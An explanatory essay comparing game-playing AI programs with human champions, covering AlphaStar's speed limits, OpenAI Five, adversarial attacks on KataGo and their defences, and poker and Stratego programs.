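Fast, accurate control can make up for a smaller army. Suppose two groups of ten soldiers are shooting at each other. A player who pulls each soldier back just before it dies, and returns it once the enemy has changed targets, may keep all ten shooting while the other side shrinks. Doing this by hand takes several precise clicks a second.

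But speed alone had never been enough to beat a professional. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the most successful earlier programs issued tens of thousands of actions a minute or saw the whole map at once, and that none had defeated a professional. AlphaStar must therefore have had something those programs lacked, but people dispute whether it would still have won at human speed.

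### Ten wins and a loss

On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO, 5–0. TLO normally plays Zerg, but DeepMind had trained AlphaStar only for games between two Protoss players, so he played Protoss. A week later AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of these results, describes MaNa as one of the ten strongest Protoss players. All the games took place on one map. The players faced a different version of the program in every game, so a weakness they found in one version might be missing from the next.

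AlphaStar received a list of all visible units and their properties, and it could give orders anywhere without moving a camera.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar hadn't won by speed. The program averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

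DeepMind also trained a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map, and on an internal leaderboard it was almost as strong as the version with the wider view. DeepMind took these results to suggest that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions, not through its click rate, reaction time or wider view. The comparison doesn't support the claim about click rate, because it changed what AlphaStar saw but left its speed unchanged, and the leaderboard came from games between programs.

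MaNa then beat the camera version of AlphaStar in a live game on 24 January 2019. He kept raiding its base with a flying transport. A commenter on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that AlphaStar could have built one aircraft to shoot the transport down. Instead it chased the transport with three aircraft that can't attack flying units.

The loss doesn't prove that the wider view decided the earlier games. The camera version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa in December. In DeepMind's internal games, versions with about that much training lost to the December versions 94% of the time. The December versions may have had the same weakness, which MaNa had not yet found.

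### How fast AlphaStar acted in battle

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, written for AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2019) used the recorded games to find when each side acted fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa averaged 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa reached 615. But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's came in the battle that probably won the game, when it was moving units separately, picking out weak targets and using special abilities.

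Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat, sometimes by holding down one key to repeat an order, but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. After excluding redundant clicks and orders to the base, he couldn't say with confidence that anyone exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. One player won with a combat peak of 215.

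In all five of its wins against MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 actions per minute (APM) or more during five seconds of combat. Korzekwa found six cases in which it averaged over 500 APM for more than five seconds. DeepMind's cap allowed up to 600 APM over five seconds, or 50 actions, and every action AlphaStar took landed exactly where it aimed.

Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he finds this harder to establish than many critics assume. He judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. But the difference between the combat figures is probably too large for these errors to explain. Nobody replayed the match with a slower AlphaStar, so we can't tell how many of the five games MaNa would have won against it.

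### The stricter limits of October 2019

For its next test, DeepMind consulted professionals and changed the limits. AlphaStar could now take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. That is 264 a minute, but the number isn't directly comparable with a human's APM. According to DeepMind's October announcement, selecting units, choosing an ability and choosing a target together counted as one action under the cap, while the game's own counter could record three. Moving the camera also used up an action, although the game doesn't count it toward APM.

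In online games as Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 EPM, slightly more than its opponents' 165, but its peak of 587 was far below their 1,814. The humans' highest numbers almost certainly come from holding down keys rather than making separate decisions.

The camera rule restricted AlphaStar less than a screen restricts a human player. AlphaStar could place buildings only inside the camera view, and for enemy units outside it, AlphaStar received their owner and position but not details such as their type or health. But Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it could select its own units anywhere, while people can select units off screen only by assigning them to keys in advance, which is less flexible. It also aimed more accurately than humans outside the camera view and less accurately inside it.

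AlphaStar's reactions were slow enough to be plausible for a person. Processing took about 110 milliseconds, and the program scheduled its next observation of the game in advance, on average 370 milliseconds later. TLO said AlphaStar's control was excellent but didn't feel superhuman, and that the conditions felt "very fair". He had the experience to judge, but he had also advised DeepMind on the limits and co-wrote the paper.

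### League training

Ordinary self-play works less well in StarCraft than in chess because some strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that trains only against its latest copy may cycle through these strategies without becoming stronger overall.

DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league. The main programs played about a third of their games against the current main programs and most of the rest against saved copies from earlier in training. To choose among the saved copies, the league gave each one a weight of

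(1 − x)^k

where x is the main program's win rate against that copy and k is a positive constant. With k = 2, a copy that it beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time. The league also included exploiters, programs trained to find weaknesses in the main programs or in the league as a whole. It ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players.

AlphaStar also relied heavily on human play. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and later training penalised it for playing too differently from humans. In a smaller experiment, a version trained without human data had an internal rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the standard version. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, surpassed its predecessors without training on human games.

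### How good the limited version was

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The table shows its results in the final test.

| Race | Rating | Games won | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 99.76% |

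All three ratings are at the level of Grandmaster, the highest league. Of the European server's approximately 90,000 ranked players, roughly 60 rated above AlphaStar's Protoss and more than 200 above its Zerg.

Battle.net's ratings use a different scale from chess. The chance that a player rated r beats one rated s is approximately

Φ((r − s) / 568)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. TLO had a rating of 6,336, so AlphaStar's Protoss should win about 46% of its games against him. Against someone rated 7,000, the top of the scale in the paper's chart, it should win about 10%. By a rough calculation, 30 games leave a standard error of about 150 points. AlphaStar's Protoss could therefore have been better than TLO, but the results give no reason to think it was the best player in the world.

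We can't conclude from the two tests that taking away AlphaStar's speed made it weaker, because DeepMind changed too much else between them. The October version had to play all three races on four maps, had trained differently, and never played an announced rematch with MaNa. Online opponents also had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues say these conditions don't directly measure how easily people could exploit the program in repeated play.

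Repeated play might have lowered AlphaStar's results considerably, because it did not learn between games. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses, and *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021), which analyses 90 of the online games, describes several. In one game, a Zerg player defended with Lurkers, units that stay invisible until the opponent builds a detector. AlphaStar could have built one but instead sent its army back and forth for minutes. A person who lost to the Lurkers once would build a detector in the next game. In another game, a human beat AlphaStar with an unusual version of a familiar early attack, placing a gun behind buildings near its base.

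### What happened when DeepMind changed the speed limit

Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaStar under different action limits and measured their strength against a fixed set of other programs.

| Limit, relative to the standard one | Actions per five seconds | Internal rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
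| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | – | 1,392 |

Action limits below or above the standard one both reduced the program's strength. Halving the limit reduced strength by only four points, which is negligible, and clear drops in strength began at a quarter of the standard limit.

The lower ratings at high speed are surprising, since a program with no speed limit could always play slowly. The lower ratings must therefore come from training. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions spent more of their training on improving unit control and less on learning varied strategies. With much longer training, the faster versions might have caught up with the slower ones or overtaken them.

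Halving the limit on AlphaStar's actions didn't hurt it badly, which is the best evidence that its strength didn't depend on acting at the very edge of human speed. But the experiment was small, with one map, only Protoss and a simplified league. The opponents were also programs, which may exploit slow play better or worse than professionals do. A fast burst of actions could help far more against a person whose hands can't keep up.

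A separate test showed a clearer effect from the view of the map. Among versions trained only on human games, one that saw the whole map beat the strongest standard computer opponent in 96% of games, while one that used the camera won 87% and so lost about three times as often.

None of these experiments tested precision. Liu argues that the October version of AlphaStar still had an unfair advantage because it never misclicked and spent no time moving a mouse. In one game, a group of fast units attacked its workers. It withdrew each injured worker separately, even though the units overlapped on the screen, and lost none. Many of a human player's actions are camera movements, and when Liu excluded these, AlphaStar made about 124 effective actions a minute, compared with 78 for its opponents.

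Liu wants future programs to play more slowly than professionals and to get some commands wrong on purpose, for example one in ten. This would be a harsh test, but a program that still won would have to be making better decisions.

### Whether fast action is fast thinking

A former semi-professional player rejected much of this debate in the discussion under *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. He argued that StarCraft skill is largely the ability to work out the right actions quickly. A beginner needs seconds to decide what a professional with years of practice decides in milliseconds. MaNa's rapid switching between groups shows that human fingers can move faster than players usually need in battle, where players are limited by how fast they can decide.

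On this view, AlphaStar's bursts of unit control count as superhuman StarCraft skill. The player compared them with speed chess, where AlphaZero would easily beat a human even though the human can move the pieces quickly enough. He also thought a program with a human's hands would make mostly the same moves.

The former player is right that quick decisions are part of the game, and it would be odd to praise them in professionals and dismiss them in a machine. But his evidence about fingers is weak, because pressing the same two keys repeatedly is much easier than selecting one injured soldier in a crowd and clicking on a safe place to send it. People who try to do that quickly sometimes click on the wrong unit. To find out whether deciding or clicking limits professionals more, researchers could give them software that selects the unit they intend without requiring accurate clicks. If their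 combat speed barely rose, his case would be much stronger.

Other participants were more concerned that AlphaStar's speed had let it skip learning strategy. One noted that the online versions rarely scouted and didn't change plans mid-game. StarCraft's designers had balanced its units for human control, so an army that should lose to its counter can win if controlled perfectly. Training does little to teach strategy to a program that can win this way. Even if fast control is a kind of intelligence, a match decided by it is poor evidence about a program's planning or deception, the abilities many people hoped StarCraft would test.

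### What a completely fair match would require

Canaan and colleagues list seven differences between humans and programs. The table applies them to the October version of AlphaStar to show how much difference remained after DeepMind's changes.

| Difference | AlphaStar | Human professional |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A list of units and their exact properties | A screen and a small overview map |
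| Action | Capped in number, with no mouse to move | Mouse and keyboard, with errors |
| Practice | Up to 16,000 games at once for 44 days | One game at a time for years |
| Stored knowledge | Imitation of 971,000 recorded games | Memory of games played and watched |
| Computing power | One graphics card in play, far more in training | A brain |
| Fear and fatigue | None | Both |
| Common sense | Could fail to respond to invisible attackers | Easily infers the need for a detector |

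DeepMind's limits addressed only the first two rows, and those only in part. DeepMind could have gone further by making the program look at a screen and control a robot hand, but the differences in the remaining rows would still favour one side or the other. The last favours the human. As Canaan and colleagues argue, only a human or nearly human opponent would remove every difference. But a cap on combat speed can show whether a program needs superhuman speed to win, even if it has practised for longer than any human could.

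### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, in a version of the game limited to a short list of characters. Its win raises similar questions about speed, but there is less published evidence than for StarCraft. Each Dota 2 player controls one character, called a hero, and must coordinate attacks with teammates.

Although the program reacted in about 200 milliseconds, which sounds human, Canaan and colleagues report that it could read the health and attack strength of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on them one by one. It also chose an ability and a target directly, without aiming a mouse. The AI researcher Mike Cook noticed that it interrupted enemy spells and combined powerful abilities more precisely than seemed humanly possible. An article on the website Motherboard called this "basically cheating", because tournaments had disqualified humans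 for using programmable mice.

Quick reactions can't fully explain OpenAI Five's win over OG. An earlier version had the same kind of access to the game but lost to professionals at Dota's main tournament in August 2018. The team that beat the program ten times in a row in its public games had only ordinary human reactions. Speed and coordination probably helped the program win most fights, but it still lost to opponents who had found a strategy it handled badly.

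### Drone racing and table tennis

A machine with a physical body is subject to some limits that programmers would otherwise have to choose. In 2023 an autonomous drone called Swift, built at the University of Zurich, raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. The pilots' drones matched Swift's in power, but Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with roughly 220 for an expert pilot. It also had data from motion sensors, which the pilots, flying by video, did not receive.

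Swift's wins are good evidence that a machine can beat champions in the physical world. They don't show that Swift won without a speed advantage, and drone racing mostly tests fast, precise control.

The result was different in table tennis, where a Google DeepMind robot arm played 29 people in 2024 and won 13 matches. It beat all the beginners and just over half of the intermediate players, but lost to every advanced player. Electronic reactions were not enough when the robot also had to move a heavy arm into position and read the spin on the ball. Robots may have improved considerably since then. These two sports suggest that a machine with a body loses some advantages, such as instant and perfect aim, but can keep its faster reactions.

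### StarCraft after AlphaStar

In June 2020 a program called SCC beat StarCraft professionals, but under looser limits than AlphaStar's. According to Liu, it averaged 250 to 400 APM, which he converts to about 295 EPM, over 100 more than AlphaStar averaged in its online games. SCC's developers didn't mention a camera limit, and Liu infers from videos that it had none. Its wins, like the December 2018 matches, therefore don't settle whether speed was the reason.

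By 2021 no program had clearly beaten the best professionals while limited to human speed and a human view of the game, and it is unclear whether any has since. In early 2019 Korzekwa asked 20 friends, colleagues and other contacts how long it would be before a program that saw only the screen and acted at human speed was clearly better than the best players. Their median answer was two years. Two years later a reader noted that this hadn't happened and suggested it was because DeepMind had stopped working on StarCraft.

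This may be the main reason humans can still claim to be better at StarCraft. AlphaStar came close to the top after one well-funded project, and its results don't suggest that it had reached a limit. But nobody has demonstrated a victory, so defenders of the every-game reading can't count one. For now, StarCraft is a weaker example than chess or Go of machines beating the best humans on even terms.

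## How humans beat superhuman Go programs without a handicap

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games without a head start against a version of KataGo that was the strongest Go program then available on KGS, a Go website. In another game he gave the program nine handicap stones, worth more than 120 points by KataGo's own estimates, and still won. He had learned to beat it from the games of an adversarial policy, a program that researchers trained solely to exploit KataGo's mistakes.

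### Training a program to beat one opponent

A program that trains by self-play learns to beat an opponent as strong as itself. Wang and colleagues instead had their attacker play against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its losses. The attacker trained only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo.

The researchers also changed the tree search so that it predicted the opponent's replies with KataGo's network instead of the attacker's. They allowed themselves to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to inspect its weights. Anyone can get more access than this by downloading KataGo, which is open source.

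The attacker began with random moves and would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so it first played early, weak versions. When it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to later versions and then let KataGo search more positions per move, up to 131,072.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules KataGo used count stones as alive even if human players would agree that they are dead. After training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the attacker got KataGo to pass too early in 99.9% of games. But this worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. After the researchers patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass early, the attacker lost every game.

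They trained a second attacker against the patched version, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The table shows this attacker's results against KataGo without the patch.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo needs to search only about 100 positions per move to play better than any human. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, while the attacker searched 600.

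### The cyclic attack on the board

Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

The attacker builds a small group in KataGo's area and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring by capturing some of the attacker's stones or connecting the ring to a safe group, but it usually plays elsewhere until it is too late.

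Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo played Black and searched 1,600 positions per move. The attacker opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began building a square of four stones that a strong player would normally consider dead. It otherwise stayed near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. From move 74 it began using the dead stones to help surround KataGo's group in the upper left. Surrounding the group took more than 100 moves.

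Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move, but KataGo missed it. The game continued for another 109 moves, with no chance of KataGo recovering.

KataGo's evaluations of these positions are badly wrong. Its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of a typical losing game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

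### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the program counts the ring's liberties more than once. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board, so information about a liberty spreads along a group from stone to stone. In a ring, that information can travel back to where it started. The network may be unable to detect that it has already counted the liberty, which would make the ring appear much safer than it is.

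Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape caused the error. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone. This broke the ring but changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. This is good evidence that the ring causes the error, though it doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

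Searching more positions helps KataGo up to a point. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, searching 1,600 positions per move, had missed its last chance to win. When it searched 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an attacker trained against deeper searches sets traps that take more moves to close. In five positions from games in which KataGo had searched a million positions per move, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

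### Why the attacker loses to beginners

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat the attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The researchers then let the public play against it on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of around 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

Elo ratings can't describe such a player. If we convert its 97.3% score against KataGo into a rating lead, we get

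400 × log₁₀(97.3 / 2.7) ≈ 620

The attacker would then be rated 620 points above KataGo and far above any human. But a novice beats it, so a rating based on games against one set of opponents can be almost useless for predicting results against another.

The attacker also did poorly against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, even though both have the same weakness. An experienced player, commenting under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, explains that the attacker had memorised particular sequences for setting up the ring, which fail when another program replies differently. A person who understands the idea can adjust to those replies.

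### Pelrine's games

Pelrine was on the research team. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about his wins, puts him at amateur 6 dan, roughly comparable to an international master in chess. According to *Human games*, the team's collection of his games, he studied the attacker's records beforehand but had no computer help while playing.

His opponent on KGS, JBXKata005, had no connection with the researchers. He lost only one of the 15 games. In that game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won while giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it searched 4,096 positions per move, and he beat both Leela Zero and KataGo when they searched 100,000.

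Pelrine beat KataGo when it was searching 100,000 positions per move. He had placed the inner group by move 36. At move 95, closing the ring was objectively KataGo's best move, so even a perfect player would have closed it, but would then have defended it. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

Other people have since used the method to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Fine Art, which had beaten Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone handicap. These programs have different developers, so the flaw is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

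### The defences and how they failed

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 test games against the new network when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won by building rings, but in a different part of the board.

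*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tested three defences against newly trained attackers.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
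| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

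The 2023 and 2024 versions of KataGo used Wu's defence, with more practice positions than before. In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It then can't capture one back, because that would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. This brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training, but the researchers then trained the attacker with the larger ring.

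For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played about 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final KataGo beat every attacker it had trained against. But the last attacker, which had trained against the final KataGo, won 42% of its games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

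The researchers also used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program to train a separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of its games at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096, where the original attacker had won 97% against undefended KataGo. The defence therefore helped considerably against an attacker trained with limited computing power.

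The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether convolution caused the weakness. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it should recognise a ring more easily. Tseng and colleagues trained one through self-play and estimated that it played at the level of the best humans when it searched 32,768 positions per move. An attacker adapted to it still won 78% of games when the transformer searched twice as many positions, so Wu's explanation can't fully account for the weakness. The researchers suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

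The type of network may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The network reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But the test used positions from existing attacks, and an attacker trained against this network would probably do better.

The defences made Pelrine's task much harder. *Positional adversarial training*, the project's page on Wu's defence, reports Pelrine's attempts against the December 2023 version. He failed in more than 20 games before a cyclic attack worked with KataGo searching 512 positions per move. The larger ring was easier, and he won with it at 4,096 positions after two failures. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo didn't search.

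### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes a new transformer network for KataGo that is significantly stronger and misreads fewer complicated fights. The announcement doesn't mention rings, and nobody seems to have published results for an attacker trained against the new network.

Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. The transformer and further training have probably made cyclic attacks harder, especially for a person playing by hand. But new attackers beat every earlier defence, so this version probably still has some weakness of this kind.

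### Average strength and worst-case strength

Suppose KataGo plays many games against an opponent x, alternating colours, and let s(x) be its expected score per game. Its average strength is the average of s(x) over the opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case strength is the lowest value of s(x) for any possible opponent. A perfect player would score at least one half against everyone, and game theorists call the shortfall from that exploitability:

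exploitability = ½ − min s(x)

KataGo scored 0.027 against the attacker when searching 4,096 positions per move, so its exploitability was at least 0.473 out of a possible 0.5. It could be higher, because a better attacker might exist. The same version of KataGo would have beaten almost any professional who played normally.

Training a program to play well on average doesn't automatically fix its worst case. If rings appear in one self-play game in 10,000, losing all of those games lowers the program's average score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. But an opponent who can produce a ring in every game can use the same flaw to win consistently.

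*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* is right if "superhuman" means that no human can beat the program. By that standard, Pelrine's results also refute, for the programs he played, the claim that machines beat humans on even terms. He started from an empty board under normal rules, and nobody had limited the program to help him. A defender could restrict the claim to opponents who don't know the program's weakness, and Shin's need for two handicap stones in 2026 supports that version. But that restriction weakens the claim in an important way, since the original was about any human.

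The claim that machines beat humans on even terms is better supported for the versions defended against these attacks. Pelrine's long run of failures suggests that he would lose a match against the December 2023 version if it searched a few thousand positions per move. A top professional who spent a year practising the attacks might do better, but no such match seems to have taken place.

The comparison also puts the program at a disadvantage, because we know much more about KataGo's worst mistakes than about any human's. Human champions have weaknesses too, and Kramnik once overlooked a checkmate in one move. But researchers can't play thousands of training games against an unchanging human champion to find the positions that cause the worst mistakes, as they can with KataGo.

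### Whether the attack counts as a human win

One objection is that a machine found the attack, and people might never have found it on their own. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Lee Sedol beat AlphaGo once without a machine's help, but he had no method he could repeat.

Given this objection, Pelrine's wins shouldn't be credited to human discovery alone, but they are still valid because he chose every move himself. Professionals such as Shin also train with Go programs, and their results still count.

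A second objection is that KataGo couldn't adapt between games. It kept making the same mistake, whereas a human who lost a large ring would be careful with rings in the next game. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' summary of the project, says that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. A program that learned between games might therefore have stopped Pelrine after a few losses.

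But attackers can adapt too, and in these experiments they kept finding new variations. The variations look much alike to humans and are about equally easy for them to defend against, yet KataGo seems to have learned each one more or less separately. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences, so a developer could make attacks take a lot of computing power without making them impossible.

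The last objection is that Go may be a special case. No comparable attack on a full-strength chess engine seems to be known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because Wang and colleagues didn't test any chess engines and leave other games to future research. The lack of a known attack on KataGo before 2022 was similarly weak evidence.

Chess engines are probably still harder to beat this way. In Go, a program can misjudge a large group for a hundred moves before the error does any damage, while a serious mistake in chess usually loses material within a few moves, soon enough for the engine's search to find it. The best-known positions that engines misjudge for a long time are fortresses, in which the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can't break. Restrepo's locked pawns worked in a similar way against Leela, earning him draws in games where he had an extra rook.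 To beat a full-strength engine from the normal starting position, a player would need a flaw that makes the engine lose rather than just draw.

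## Games with hidden information, partners and negotiation

Programs have beaten the best humans at several games with hidden cards or pieces, including poker and Stratego, so the pattern extends well beyond chess and Go. The claim that machines beat humans at every game is harder to defend for bridge, Diplomacy and Hanabi, where players also have to cooperate.

### Why hidden information calls for random play

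A strong chess move stays strong even if the opponent sees it coming. In poker, a player who bets only with good cards will find that everybody folds, so good players sometimes bluff. Suppose two players have reached the last bet of a hand with $100 in the pot. One of them holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and bets $100. The other can pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If a fraction q of the bets are bluffs, paying earns on average

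200q − 100(1 − q)

dollars, which is zero when q = 1/3. If the first player bluffs more than that, the second should always pay, and if less, always fold. Bluffing exactly a third of the time leaves nothing to exploit, but the player has to mix the bluffs in at random, because an opponent could learn any regular pattern.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, as long as the players take turns in any seat that has an advantage. Such a player, unlike KataGo, has an exploitability of zero.

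But an unexploitable strategy may not win the most. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. This breaks even on average against everyone, including a person who always plays rock, whom you could beat every time by playing paper. In poker, an equilibrium strategy wins money because opponents make costly mistakes, but a player who targeted those mistakes could win more. Targeting them is risky because the opponent may notice and change strategy.

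Hidden information also breaks the tree search that works in chess. Suppose a program looks one move ahead in rock-paper-scissors and assumes that the opponent will play rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. Every option then looks equally good, so the program may play rock every time, and the opponent will soon switch to paper.

### Poker

In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days for a prize pool of $200,000. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet) and beat each of the four individually. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Libratus finished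 $1,766,250 ahead in chips, or about $14.70 a hand.

Libratus started from a rough strategy for the whole game, which it had learned through self-play by treating similar hands and bet sizes as identical. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better the actions it rejected would have done, and then chose the better ones more often. During the match, it calculated a finer strategy for the later betting rounds. Overnight, it computed better responses to some of the bet sizes the professionals used most, rather than trying to exploit the professionals. The professionals therefore helped to close gaps in its strategy by looking for them, whereas the version of KataGo that Pelrine beat kept making the same mistake.

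Even so, Libratus was probably exploitable. In a small poker variant that the researchers could analyse exactly, their method for handling unexpected bets reduced the most an opponent could win from 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand to 119. That is still almost as much as Libratus won per hand against the professionals.

Theory is much less help with six players. If each player independently picks an equilibrium strategy, the combination may not be an equilibrium, and no strategy is guaranteed not to lose. The strength of Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six-player no-limit hold'em, therefore had to be shown by its results in play. Its search allowed for opponents who changed strategy later in the hand, for example by folding or raising more often. Before acting, it also worked out what it would do with every set of cards it might hold, so that its bets revealed little about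 the cards it had.

In 2019 Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five players at a time from a pool of 13 professionals. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 after a correction for luck. This is good evidence that Pluribus was ahead, but its true margin could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 100 thousandths. In a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Together they lost an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15.

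Computing Pluribus's basic strategy would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices, and the program played on two ordinary processors.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the enemy flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it fights. Two-player hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, far too many for the methods used in poker.

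DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by playing against itself and did not use search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as playing at a human expert level, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks it third among players on Gravon, a games website.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this ranking overstates DeepNash's strength. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games on Gravon, but most strong players had already left the site, and its opponents didn't know they were facing a program whose weaknesses they could safely exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues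 built a rival program, so they have a reason to stress DeepNash's failures, but the championship results support their argument. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

Their own program, Ataraxos, played 20 games in 2025 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom they call the most decorated Stratego player. He had three weeks to play them, so he could prepare between games, and he knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos lost only one game. The table gives its results in full Stratego and in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side.

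| Game | Opponent | Wins, losses, draws for Ataraxos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 15, 1, 4 | 85% |
| Stratego | Visitors to the 2025 world championship | 38, 2, 0 | 95% |
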